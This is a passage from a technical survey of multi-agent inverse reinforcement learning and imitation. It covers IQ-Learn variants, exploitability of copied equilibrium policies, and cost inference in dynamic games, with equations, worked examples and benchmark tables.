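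$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

It also determines the reward. By the Bellman equation, Q equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Suppose a driver's Q is 5 for turning left at a fork and 2.8 for turning right, so the driver turns left 90 percent of the time. If the left road leads to a place with value 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, future rewards account for 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 of the Q for turning left, and the immediate reward is the remaining 0.5.

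To find Q, the algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[r(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{4\alpha}\, r(s,a)^2\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The first term favours high rewards for the expert's actions, with a penalty that keeps those rewards small, and the second discourages high values at the starting state $s_0$. For a table of Q-values, this objective has a single peak, so it can be maximised without adversarial training.

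Garg and colleagues also describe an offline version that uses only the recording. Its objective simplifies to the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s) - r(s,a)^2/4\alpha$ over the recorded steps. The first term is ordinary behavioural cloning, and the second is a penalty on large rewards, which is the only term that uses the recorded next states.

The penalty also determines which reward is recovered. Adding the same amount to Q for every action in a state leaves the policy unchanged but changes the reward by a shaping term, and Kang notes that only the penalty selects among the resulting rewards. It can select a bad one. For a driver who always takes the same route to a shop, the offline objective is highest when every recorded turn earns zero and every other turn earns a large negative reward. An agent trained on this reward would keep to the old route after the shop had moved. *Inverse Reinforcement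 Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) instead makes the choice of reward explicit, for example by assuming that the reward for one action in each state is known.

The method imitates experts well. From a single demonstration, a simulated humanoid scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On a hopping robot, the inferred rewards correlated at 0.99 with the true ones, but Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and so do not transfer easily. The robot experiments used an online version of the method, which still trains in the environment.

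Instability did not disappear either. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, report that the scale of Q is arbitrary and that its training targets can explode. They also analyse a change that Garg and colleagues made in practice, which was to penalise rewards on the learner's behaviour as well as the expert's. The best reward against a given learner is then proportional to

$$\frac{\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

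where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner. Like the output of GAIL's discriminator, it carries no information once the two match.

### Averaging over the other agents

A Q-function for a whole group would need a value for every joint action in every state. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid this by giving each agent a Q-function averaged over what the others do:

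$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

Their method, MAMQL, assumes that each demonstrator applies the logistic rule to these averages, so the demonstrations form a quantal response equilibrium. It then trains each $\bar Q_i$ with the IQ-Learn objective.

MAMQL returns both policies and rewards. The Bellman equation gives only each agent's averaged reward, so MAMQL fits another network, which takes all agents' actions as input, to reproduce those averages. Many different rewards have the same averages, so the network's regularisation determines which one it learns.

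Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on simulated experts in three environments. In Gems, two agents collect private gems worth 1 each, or purple gems worth 6 that they can collect only together. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In the driving task, four cars cross an intersection. The table gives average rewards.

| | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
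| Behavioural cloning | about 4.5 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

MAMQL converged after 4,000 to 13,000 episodes of practice, compared with 100,000 for MA-AIRL. It therefore needs much less interaction, but it still needs some. It also requires discrete actions. (The amount of expert data is unclear, because the paper gives the dataset sizes in steps in one place and in episodes in another.)

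These gains probably come from some part of the training other than the averaging. Averaging over the others' actions takes a lot of computation, so the implementation uses the single next state in the recording instead. With an inverse temperature of 1, each agent's update then has the same form as in IQ-Learn applied to that agent separately, yet separate IQ-Learn did far worse.

### Factorised values for teams

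Bui and colleagues consider teams whose members share one reward but see only part of the state. Their method, MIFQ, gives each agent a function $Q_i(o_i, a_i)$ of its own observation and action, and computes the agent's value $V_i$ from it with the same formula as in IQ-Learn. Two "mixing networks", $M_Q$ and $M_V$, then combine these into values for the team:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = -M_Q(-Q_1, \dots, -Q_n), \qquad V_{\text{tot}} = M_V(V_1, \dots, V_n).$$

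Other networks set the mixing weights according to the full state. Because the weights are never negative, raising any agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can therefore apply the logistic rule to its own $Q_i$, and the resulting policies also optimize the team's training objective. With suitable mixing networks, that objective has a single peak in the individual Q-values. However, the proof requires the agents' Q-functions to be independent, while the implementation uses one shared network for all agents.

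The demonstrators in the experiments were cooperative teams trained by reinforcement learning. They fought StarCraft II battles with five or ten units on each side, competed for gold in teams of two, and performed tasks in particle worlds with two or three agents. The simulator controlled all the opponents. The table shows win rates in percent after training on 4,096 demonstrations. Protoss, Terran and Zerg are the three StarCraft factions.

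| | Protoss, 10 vs 10 | Terran, 10 vs 10 | Zerg, 10 vs 10 | Gold, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90.3 | 81.7 | 76.3 | 69.8 |
| Behavioural cloning | 5.5 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 16.6 | 14.1 | 16.4 | 6.6 |
| IQ-Learn with summed values | 38.3 | 35.9 | 17.2 | 11.7 |
| MA-GAIL | 28.3 | 1.0 | 31.2 | 20.9 |
| MA-AIRL | 19.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 17.2 |
| MIFQ | 77.3 | 72.7 | 59.4 | 39.8 |

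Bui and colleagues also tried mixing networks with two activation functions that break the single-peak guarantee. MIFQ won 41 to 64 percent of the ten-unit battles with one function and 30 to 46 percent with the other. These win rates are well below its original ones, but only one is below a rival's in the table, so some of MIFQ's advantage does not depend on the guarantee. The table omits the strongest rival in these battles, which won 51 to 64 percent of them. That rival also adapts IQ-Learn, but uses one Q-function for the whole team. In the particle worlds, behavioural cloning beat MIFQ on two of the three tasks.

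The size of the gap to MA-AIRL also varies between studies. On the task in which a speaker guides a listener, MA-AIRL scored −125.5 in Bui and colleagues' test, while their expert scored −19.4. Yu and colleagues had found that MA-AIRL matched the expert on a task of the same kind, but they started it from cloned policies and used somewhat more demonstrations.

MIFQ produces policies, not usable rewards. The learned policies would not usually be noisily optimal for a team reward computed as $Q_{\text{tot}} - \gamma V_{\text{tot}}$, because, as Bui and colleagues note, the equation linking values to Q-values cannot in general hold for both the individuals and the team. They also do not compare this reward with the true one in their experiments. MIFQ removes the discriminator but still needs a simulator, because it collects new behaviour throughout training.

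### Working from a recording alone

Nobody can ask recorded mice to try out a half-trained policy, and a realistic simulator of their behaviour is hard to build. Zhang and colleagues designed MA-UITD for such data. It assumes that an agent's reward depends only on the state it arrives in, as a weighted sum of features:

$$r_i(s') = w_i^\top \Phi(s').$$

The method learns features Φ that all agents share, and each agent $i$ has its own weights $w_i$. The method also learns successor features $\bar\Psi_i$, which are the discounted totals of each feature that agent $i$ can expect after an action. They are "belief-conditioned" because they average over what the agent expects the others to do. The value of action $a_i$ in state $s$ is then $w_i^\top \bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)$.

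For example, a mouse might expect a step towards its partner to lead to 3 discounted time steps near the partner and 1 in the food zone, and a step towards the zone to lead to 1 near the partner and 2 in the zone. If its reward weights are 0.5 for being near the partner and 2 for being in the zone, the two steps have values of 3.5 and 4.5. Under the logistic rule with an inverse temperature of 1, the mouse steps towards the zone 73 percent of the time.

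One part of the training adjusts the successor features and weights so that recorded actions score higher than alternatives. The other enforces

$$\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s') + \gamma\, \bar\Psi_i(s',a_i')\big].$$

The recording contains samples of the next state s′ and next action $a_i'$, and the method estimates the average over the other animals' actions from their recorded behaviour. It therefore doesn't need a simulator or the transition probabilities, and it also handles continuous actions.

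Zhang and colleagues set each agent's beliefs to match how the others behaved in the data, which again amounts to assuming a quantal response equilibrium.

MA-UITD was compared with MA-AIRL and MAMQL in three two-agent simulations, using between 500 and 4,000 recorded episodes. In Simple Spread, the agents have to cover two landmarks. In Simple Push, an adversary tries to keep the other agent away from a target. The version of Gems used here ends when the agents collect a gem. The table shows the correlation between inferred and true rewards at individual time steps, with discrete actions.

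| | Simple Spread | Simple Push, adversary | Simple Push, other agent | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-AIRL | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| MAMQL | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| MA-UITD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

In Gems, 51 percent of the gems that MAMQL's agents collected were purple, close to the demonstrators' 50 percent, even though MAMQL's rewards barely correlated with the true ones. One would expect this if the behaviour determines the policy and the penalty determines the reward. MAMQL did worse in Simple Spread, where its policies also scored below MA-AIRL's, at −28.1 against −22.1. MA-UITD reached −21.8, close to the expert's −21.6.

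These tests suit MA-UITD's assumptions. The true rewards depend on the states the agents reach, and in Simple Spread the reward networks received the distances between agents and landmarks as input. With continuous actions, the correlation remained 0.83 in Simple Spread but fell to 0.34 for the adversary in Simple Push.

Zhang and colleagues warn that demonstrations provide little evidence about rewards in states that never occur in them. Reward estimates for those states depend mostly on the regularisation and the form of the network. If two skilled drivers never crash in the recording, the inferred reward for a crash is an extrapolation, and it might be high enough that an agent trained on it learns to crash. Online methods are partly protected against this, because a learner that starts crashing provides examples of behaviour that the experts avoided. In the mouse data, distances below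 the 5th percentile are sparsely sampled, and the followers' inferred reward rises most steeply at short distances.

### Agents that are still learning

All these methods assume that the demonstrators' behaviour has settled. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) replaces the assumption of equilibrium with a weaker one, that players learn well enough to have little regret, meaning that no fixed action would have earned them much more over the whole record. This assumption covers many learning rules, but it yields a set of possible payoffs instead of a single estimate.

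An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, obtain a single estimate by assuming a particular learning rule. They want to recover a payoff mechanism, the rule that converts everyone's actions into a payoff for each agent, such as a platform's secret bonus scheme. Each agent keeps a score for every action and updates it after each round:

$$q_i(a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\, q_i(a) + \eta\, u_i(a, a_{-i}).$$

Here $u_i(a, a_{-i})$ is what the agent would have earned from action a given what the others just did, and η is the learning rate. The agent then chooses an action by applying the logistic rule to its scores, with occasional random exploration. DIML represents the mechanism as a neural network, runs this learning process under it, and adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. DIML doesn't require the demonstrators to be good at the game, but it assumes they know what their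 unchosen actions would have earned.

The stag hunt shows why an agent's learning is informative about its payoffs. When the partner chooses stag, the hunter's scores move towards favouring stag by 1, and when the partner chooses hare, they move towards favouring hare by 3. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an inverse temperature of 1, the hunter's log-odds of choosing stag in the next round are therefore 0.4 lower if the partner has just chosen hare rather than stag. An observer can use these reactions to estimate the hunter's payoffs for each of the partner's actions separately, whereas settled play reveals only their average.

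An and Du prove that, for each combination of the others' actions, behaviour determines the differences between the payoffs of an agent's own actions. Behaviour does not reveal a bonus that depends only on what the others do. The proof replaces the full learning process with a simpler model, in which agents respond directly to one another's current actions and the observer knows the inverse temperature.

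In the experiments, simulated agents played repeated games using the assumed learning rule. With four agents, five actions and a randomly generated payoff network, DIML recovered payoff differences more accurately than a method that estimated a separate payoff for every joint action. With three agents facing congestion tolls or public goods subsidies, a model given the correct form of the payoffs did better than DIML. In games with 40 to 300 agents, where payoffs depended only on an agent's own action and how many others chose each action, DIML's payoff errors remained small, but its predictions of group behaviour worsened as the number of agents grew.

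The resulting payoff function is usable if the learning rule is right. When An and Du gave DIML incorrect learning parameters, such as the wrong inverse temperature, its predictions for agents with new parameters failed badly. DIML can also fail to recover the payoffs if the agents explore too little.

An outsider who can intervene can learn agents' payoffs without waiting for them to explore. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), a principal learns the payoffs of low-regret players by offering payments and sending signals. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026), a moderator only recommends actions and infers the players' incentives from how they respond.

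## Does copying equilibrium play produce an equilibrium?

Researchers usually judge imitated policies by how much reward they collect. Agents that perfectly copy the experts' equilibrium play collect as much as the experts did, as long as they all keep to the copied behaviour. But their policies may not be in equilibrium, because one agent might gain by changing its policy.

### An intruder who never comes in

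The Nash gap of a joint policy π, also called its exploitability, is the largest gain from deviating:

$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) = \max_i \max_{\pi_i'} \big[ V^i(\pi_i', \pi^{-i}) - V^i(\pi) \big].$$

The gap is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium. Its values use the true rewards, so researchers can compute it only in tests where they know those rewards. Some papers on two-player zero-sum games add the two players' gains instead of taking the larger one, which at most doubles the result.

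Suppose an intruder decides whether to enter a building that has a guard. If the intruder stays away, both get 0. If the intruder enters, the guard has to block one of two exits, only one of which leads out. The guard gets 1 for blocking that exit and −3 for blocking the other, and the intruder gets the negative of the guard's payoff. An expert guard knows which exit to block, so the intruder would get −1 by entering. In equilibrium, the intruder always stays away.

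A recording of a thousand evenings therefore never shows the guard blocking an exit. A copy of the guard can match the recording perfectly and still have to guess which exit to block when someone enters. If it picks an exit at random, an intruder who enters gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on average, so the Nash gap is 1. Always blocking the same exit is no safer, because the recording does not show which exit is right, and a longer recording would not show it either.

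A single agent does not have this problem. Its return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the agent takes that action in that state. A learner that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does therefore gets the same return under any reward, and states that neither reaches contribute nothing. In a game, another player can lead the learner into those states.

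### Matching values and limiting regret

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies this difference for a mediator, such as a navigation app that recommends routes to many drivers. The mediator learns from an expert's recommendations. Its value gap is the most any driver loses when everyone obeys the mediator rather than the expert. Its regret is the most any driver could gain by disobeying while the others obey. Zero regret means the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium. The regret gap is the mediator's regret minus the expert's.

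For a single agent, the value gap and the regret gap are equal, because both the learner's regret and the expert's are measured against the same best possible return, which cancels out. In a game, the best return available to a deviating agent depends on how the others respond. If $J_i(\sigma)$ is agent i's value when everyone follows σ, and $J_i(\sigma, \phi)$ is its value when it alone deviates according to φ, then

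$$J_i(\sigma,\phi) - J_i(\sigma) = \underbrace{J_i(\sigma,\phi) - J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)}_{\text{copies' response against experts' response}} + \underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E,\phi) - J_i(\sigma_E)}_{\text{gain from deviating among experts}} + \underbrace{J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)}_{\text{loss of value}}.$$

For the intruder who enters, the three terms are 2, −1 and 0, which add up to the gain of 1. Matching the recording reduces the loss of value to zero but does not limit the difference between the copies' response and the experts'.

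Tang and colleagues construct a game with H steps in which a learner matches every visit of a zero-regret expert, yet has a regret of H − 2. The two agents share a reward, so an agent that gains by deviating also benefits its partner. Regret therefore measures whether a joint policy is stable, not whether anyone is harmed. In a zero-sum game like the guard's, though, one player's gain from deviating is the other's loss. If nobody will deviate, for instance because one controller runs the whole team, matching values is enough.

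More training in the environment does not solve the problem. Suppose the expert spends at least a fraction β of its time in every state, and let ε be the imitation error and u a limit on how much one joint action can change an agent's future return. Tang and colleagues show that the regret gap is then at most of order εuH/β, both for behavioural cloning and for IRL that trains its policies in the environment. For a single agent, such training improves the worst-case value gap from order εH² to εH. It brings no comparable improvement in regret, because the learner finds out where its actions lead but not what the expert would do there. The discriminators of MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL do not supply this information either, because they compare the learners only with recorded behaviour.

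Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that remove the factor 1/β. MALICE gives more weight to demonstrations in states that a deviation would make more common, and BLADES queries the expert for actions in the states that deviations reach. Both work through every possible deviation, which is feasible only in tiny games. An agent with four actions in each of 72 states, for example, has more than 10⁴³ deterministic policies. Their paper contains no experiments.

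### How much data copying needs

A recording does not have to cover every state, only those that someone exploiting the copies would visit. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, use this to bound the Nash gap of behavioural cloning in two-player zero-sum games. With N recorded trajectories, S states and at most A actions per player, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

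$$\text{NashGap} \le C \cdot \frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{S A \log^2(2S/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The concentrability coefficient C measures how poorly the recording covers the states that an exploiting player would reach. This player responds as well as possible to the copy of its opponent, but faces the real expert. Each state has a ratio, which is the share of time this pair spends there divided by the state's share of the recording. C is the sum of the largest ratios for the two players. If a state makes up 1 percent of the recording but 30 percent of the exploiting player's time, C is at least 30. Doubling C quadruples the number of trajectories needed for the same guarantee. If the exploiting player reaches a state that never occurs in the recording, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

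The bound shows how the difficulty scales but is far too loose for deciding how much data to collect. With 72 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and the best possible coverage (C = 2), guaranteeing a Nash gap of 1 would take almost 50 billion trajectories.

Freihaut and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from a recording can avoid the dependence on coverage. They construct a zero-sum game with an infinite coefficient in which any such method has an expected Nash gap of at least 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the transition probabilities. In the unrecorded part of the game, each pair of actions leads to a different state. Knowing where the actions lead doesn't help, because the learner cannot tell which of those states favour which player.

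The paper also suggests that cloning should work if best responses to the experts stay within the recorded states, because the copies approach the experts as data accumulate. But this happens only in the recorded states. The best response to the expert guard is to stay away, which the recording covers completely, so the condition holds. Yet the best response to the copied guard is to enter.

In an October 2025 follow-up, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues correct this. They argue that the relevant coefficient is a larger one, $C_{\max}$, which covers best responses to every possible policy, including moves that would be foolish against an expert. They give a lower bound of order $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ on the data needed for a Nash gap of ε, while cloning needs at most order $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$. If the lower bound is right, no other method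 that learns only from recorded play can improve on cloning's dependence on ε.

Their proof needs repair, however. It relies on a state missing from the recording, where the players play a coin-matching game that slightly favours player 1. With the published payoffs, a copy of player 1 that shows heads half the time breaks even at worst, so player 2 gains nothing by moving to that state. The guard's game, where guessing loses on average, supports their conclusion for states that never occur in the recording. Proving the stated rate for states that occur rarely would require an example with different payoffs.

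### Asking the expert

A learner that can question the expert does not depend on what the recording covers. In the guard's game, one answer about which exit to block would be enough.

MAIL-BRO is one of two algorithms that Freihaut and colleagues propose in their first paper. In each round, it obtains a best response to each copied policy and plays the two against each other. It then asks what the expert would do in a state reached during play, and moves the copied policy towards the expert's answer. MAIL-BRO assumes that an oracle supplies the best responses, because computing them would normally require the reward, which the learner does not know.

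MURMAIL replaces the best response with an opponent trained to find states where the copy and the expert disagree most. An opponent can do better against the copy than against the expert only by reaching states where the two differ, so reducing the worst disagreement also limits exploitation. MURMAIL measures disagreement as the squared distance between the copy's and the expert's action probabilities, and estimating it requires two independent samples of the expert's action in the same state.

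The October paper's algorithm, MAIL-WARM, separates exploration from imitation. It learns to reach each state while the expert plays the other role, records the expert's actions along the way, and then applies ordinary cloning to these new recordings. The table leaves out factors that depend on the number of states, the number of actions, and the length of the game.

| Method | Requirements | Expert data for a Nash gap of ε | Effect of halving ε |
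|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recording with finite $C_{\max}$ | $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times as much |
| MAIL-BRO | Expert to query, best-response oracle | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | Expert to query | $1/\varepsilon^8$ | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | Expert to query | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |

Freihaut and colleagues compared three of these methods on a 72-state game in which two agents race to a corner of a 3 × 3 grid. The Nash gap of behavioural cloning stayed constant as it received more data. Using demonstrations from a mixture of several equilibria, which covers more states, lowered the gap but did not remove it. The gaps of MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM shrank with more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL.

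Cloning can also succeed in unrecorded states if they resemble recorded ones. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, describe states and actions by features and replace $C_{\max}$ with a coefficient that measures how well the recording covers the features. On the same grid, cloning failed with a separate feature for every state and action and with hand-designed features based on relative positions, but its Nash gap fell to zero with features from a linear neural network. Finding such features is difficult, so Viano and colleagues developed an algorithm that queries the expert. The number of queries in its guarantee depends on the number of features rather than states.

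They tested a neural-network version of this algorithm on larger games, with perfect solvers as the experts. In tic-tac-toe it reduced the Nash gap, while cloning did not. In Connect Four, where computing the gap is intractable, they measured how often the copied first player won. Against an approximate best response, the algorithm's player won 21 percent of games and the cloned player won none. Against the weakest opponent, a solver with added noise, the algorithm's player won 97 percent and the cloned player 54 percent. A first player who plays perfectly always wins, so the algorithm's player was still highly exploitable.

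These algorithms suit experts that are programs or people willing to answer questions. MAIL-WARM also needs the expert to play against an opponent that deliberately explores, which is impossible with an existing recording of drivers or mice.

### When copying is safe

*Matching Multiple Experts* looks for conditions under which a small imitation error guarantees a small Nash gap. If the experts visit every state, a learner that exactly matches how often they take each joint action in each state has copied their whole policy, so its Nash gap is zero.

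Matching only the experts' states does not guarantee an equilibrium, even with full coverage. The paper gives an example with three states and two players who share a reward. When both experts always choose the first action, they earn an average of 2/3 per step. If one always chooses the second action, the pair visits each state as often as before but earns an average of −1 per step. That player could gain 5/3 per step by switching back, a discounted total of about 17 when γ = 0.9. This matters when an observer records positions but not actions.

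Copying is also safe if each expert has a dominant strategy, a policy that is best whatever the others do. An agent facing the copies then can't do better than to play its expert's policy. If the copies are accurate in the recorded states, switching to that policy keeps everyone in those states, where its copy already plays the same way, so the agent gains nothing. The intruder has no dominant strategy, because entering is a mistake against an expert guard but the right choice against one who guesses.

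For n agents with dominant strategies, the paper proves that

$$\text{NashGap} \le \frac{2n\,\varepsilon_{BC}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_{BC}$ is the average distance between an agent's action probabilities and its expert's in the recorded states, taken for the worst-copied agent. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences, so it is at most 2. With two agents and γ = 0.9, the bound is 400 times the error. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the gap can never exceed 20, so the bound is informative only when the error is below 0.05. This corresponds to shifting 2.5 percent of the probability from one action to another.

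For games between the dominant-strategy case and the general case, the guarantee depends on how much an agent's best response changes when the others' policies change slightly. The paper adds a term for this sensitivity to the bound. In some games a tiny change in the others' policies changes the best response abruptly, even though the experts visit every state. Rewarding random behaviour makes best responses change more smoothly, which is another reason to prefer noisy equilibria. But computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given imitation error can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even when all the rewards are known.

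### Replanning with an inferred reward

A reward specifies the goal, so an agent can use it to work out what to do in states the experts never visited. Suppose recordings from other buildings show that guards try to catch intruders. A new guard who knows this goal and has a floor plan can work out which exit to block without having seen anyone block it.

This works only if the reward is right in the unvisited states. Let $\hat\pi$ be an equilibrium under the inferred rewards $\hat R$, and assume that the transition probabilities are known. A lemma by Freihaut and Ramponi then limits what agent i can gain by deviating under the true rewards R:

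$$V^i(\pi_i', \hat\pi^{-i}) - V^i(\hat\pi) \le \sum_{s,a} w'(s,a)\big[R^i(s,a) - \hat R^i(s,a)\big] + \sum_{s,a} \hat w(s,a)\big[\hat R^i(s,a) - R^i(s,a)\big].$$

Here $a$ is a joint action, $\hat w$ counts discounted visits when everyone follows $\hat\pi$, and $w'$ counts them when agent i deviates. (In the preprint, the difference in the $\hat w$ sum has the opposite sign.) An error in the reward therefore matters both where the agents go under $\hat\pi$ and where a deviation would take them.

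The recording of the guard and the intruder doesn't determine which exit to block, since the feasible reward set contains rewards for blocking either one. If the observer picks the wrong reward, the new guard blocks the wrong exit, and an intruder who enters gains 3. Guessing at random would limit the intruder's gain to 1, so replanning with a wrong reward can be worse than copying. Whether IRL does better than copying depends on the assumptions that extend the reward to unvisited states, such as the assumption that the reward depends on a small set of features that also occur in the demonstrations.

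Published tests of multi-agent IRL rarely check whether the copied policies are exploitable under the true rewards. Tang and colleagues note that most experimental work on multi-agent imitation aims to match values. The tests of MA-GAIL, MA-AIRL, MAMQL, MIFQ and MA-UITD described above report returns, win rates or correlations with the true reward. Goktas and colleagues report how much agents could gain by deviating from the observed play under the inferred payoffs. This checks whether the payoffs explain the data, not whether agents trained on them would be exploitable under the true payoffs. The studies that do measure exploitability under the true rewards are mainly those by Freihaut, Viano and their colleagues, which test imitation without inferring a reward.

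In large games, the exact Nash gap is usually infeasible to compute, but researchers who have a simulator and the true reward can find a lower bound. They replace one learned policy with a new agent and train it against the others, which stay frozen. This is an ordinary single-agent problem. Any improvement over the replaced policy is a lower bound on the gap, and the return and correlation scores would have missed it.

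## Inverse dynamic games: reading costs off the optimality conditions

An engineer who studies cars or robots usually knows their equations of motion and can list what an agent might care about, such as speed, effort and distance from others, but doesn't know how much weight each agent gives each item. If an agent's inputs are optimal, no small change to them lowers its cost. Because states and inputs vary smoothly, the engineer can use calculus to check this condition on a recording. The condition gives equations rather than inequalities, and they are linear in the unknown weights.

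### From a recording to linear equations

Let the state x follow a known equation of motion, and let player i's cost be a weighted sum of known features $\phi_i$ with unknown weights $\theta_i$:

$$\dot x = f(x, u_1, \dots, u_N), \qquad J_i = \int_0^T \theta_i^\top \phi_i(x, u_1, \dots, u_N)\, dt.$$

The dot means rate of change, and $u_i$ is player i's input. An input affects the player's cost immediately and also later, through the state. The costate $\psi_i(t)$ captures the later effect. It is the amount by which player i's remaining cost would rise, per unit, if the state were slightly higher at time t. In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, each player's inputs satisfy

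$$\Big(\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial u_i}\Big)^{\!\top}\theta_i + \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}\Big)^{\!\top}\psi_i = 0, \qquad \dot\psi_i + \Big(\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\theta_i + \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\psi_i = 0,$$

with $\psi_i(T) = 0$, because nothing matters after the end. The input condition on the left balances immediate and later effects, and the costate condition on the right determines how the later effect changes over time. These are the continuous-time counterpart of the KKT conditions, the first-order equations for an optimum under constraints.

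Computing the equilibrium requires solving these equations for all players at once. But an observer with a complete recording can insert the recorded states and inputs, which turns all the derivatives into known numbers. The equations are then linear in the remaining unknowns, $\theta_i$ and $\psi_i$. The residual method estimates these by minimising the sum of the squared violations of the equations over the recording. Peters and colleagues trace its use in open-loop games to a 2017 paper by Rothfuß and colleagues.

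The only weights and costates in player i's equations are player i's own, and the other players' inputs enter as data. The observer can therefore solve a separate small least-squares problem for each player without solving the game. In *Inverse Open-Loop Noncooperative Differential Games and Inverse Optimal Control*, Molloy, Inga and colleagues reduce each player's problem to a quadratic programme whose unknowns are the weights and the initial costate. They set one weight to 1, which rules out the all-zero solution and fixes the scale.

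### Two players and one state

A small example shows how much the inferred costs depend on what each player expects of the other. The state is a single number $x$ that follows $\dot x = x + u_1 + u_2$, so it moves away from zero unless the players counteract it. The observed rules are $u_1 = -2x$ and $u_2 = -x$, which together give $\dot x = -2x$. Each player's cost is the integral of $q_i x^2 + u_i^2$ over an infinite horizon, and the observer wants to infer $q_1$ and $q_2$.

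For player 1, the input condition is $2u_1 + \psi_1 = 0$, so $\psi_1 = 4x$ and $\dot\psi_1 = -8x$. The costate condition includes the derivative of $\dot x$ with respect to $x$, which depends on how player 2 would react to a change in $x$. If player 2 follows the feedback rule $u_2 = -x$, player 1's dynamics become $\dot x = x + u_1 - x = u_1$. The derivative is then zero, the costate condition becomes $-8x + 2q_1 x = 0$, and $q_1 = 4$. Similarly, if player 1 follows the feedback rule $u_1 = -2x$, player 2's dynamics become $\dot x = -x + u_2$, and the same steps give $q_2 = 3$.

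| What the observer assumes about each player | $q_1$ | $q_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| It expects the other to follow a feedback rule | 4 | 3 |
| It expects the other to follow a fixed plan (open-loop) | 2 | 1 |
| It acts as if the other did not exist | 0 | −1 |

Ignoring the other player gives absurd answers. With $q_1 = 0$, player 1 would not care where the state is and would only use the least control effort that keeps it from diverging. With $q_2 = -1$, player 2 would prefer the state to be far from zero.

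The two game models give different weights because they assume different responses between the players. When player 1 pushes the state towards zero, a player 2 who follows a feedback rule pushes less, which offsets part of player 1's effort. A player 1 who expects this response must put more weight on the state than one who pushes equally hard but expects no response.

In feedback games, the observer also has to know how the other players' inputs would change with the state. If this relationship is linear, the observer can estimate it from the recording by least squares. For nonlinear games, *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) warns that the residual method may have numerical problems because the first-order conditions of a feedback equilibrium are difficult to evaluate.

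### What a recording has to contain

The least-squares problem has a unique solution only if the recording is informative enough. Molloy and colleagues derive rank conditions for uniqueness, which fail if the recording is too short or the state never changes. For example, an observer can learn little about how a driver trades comfort against safety by watching them cruise at constant speed in an empty lane.

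They test two versions of the method. The soft version allows small violations of both conditions. The hard version imposes the costate condition exactly, including $\psi_i(T) = 0$, and checks the input condition only at chosen times, so it can skip moments when an input is at its limit. The input condition need not hold at those moments because, for example, a driver with the brake fully pressed might want to brake harder.

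A single-player example with $\dot x = u$ shows how the two versions differ. The player's cost contains $u^2$, $x^2$ and $xu$, with weights 1, 5 and 2. The hard version recovers all three weights, but the soft version cannot. Because $xu$ equals $x\dot x$, the rate of change of $x^2/2$, its total depends only on where the state starts and ends, so it acts as a penalty on the final state. The soft version leaves out the condition at the end, so it cannot recover this penalty. The hard version's estimate of the third weight is fragile because it depends on the state at the end of the recording, which has fallen from 1 to about 0.002.

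Their larger test has two players flying in three dimensions, modelled on birds that avoid mid-air collisions. Each player has seven features: the inverse squared distance to the other player, and the squares of its acceleration and position along each axis. From noise-free equilibrium trajectories, the soft version recovered every weight to within 0.05 percent, and the hard version, which needed only three sampling times, recovered every weight to within 0.17 percent.

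### When the assumed game is wrong

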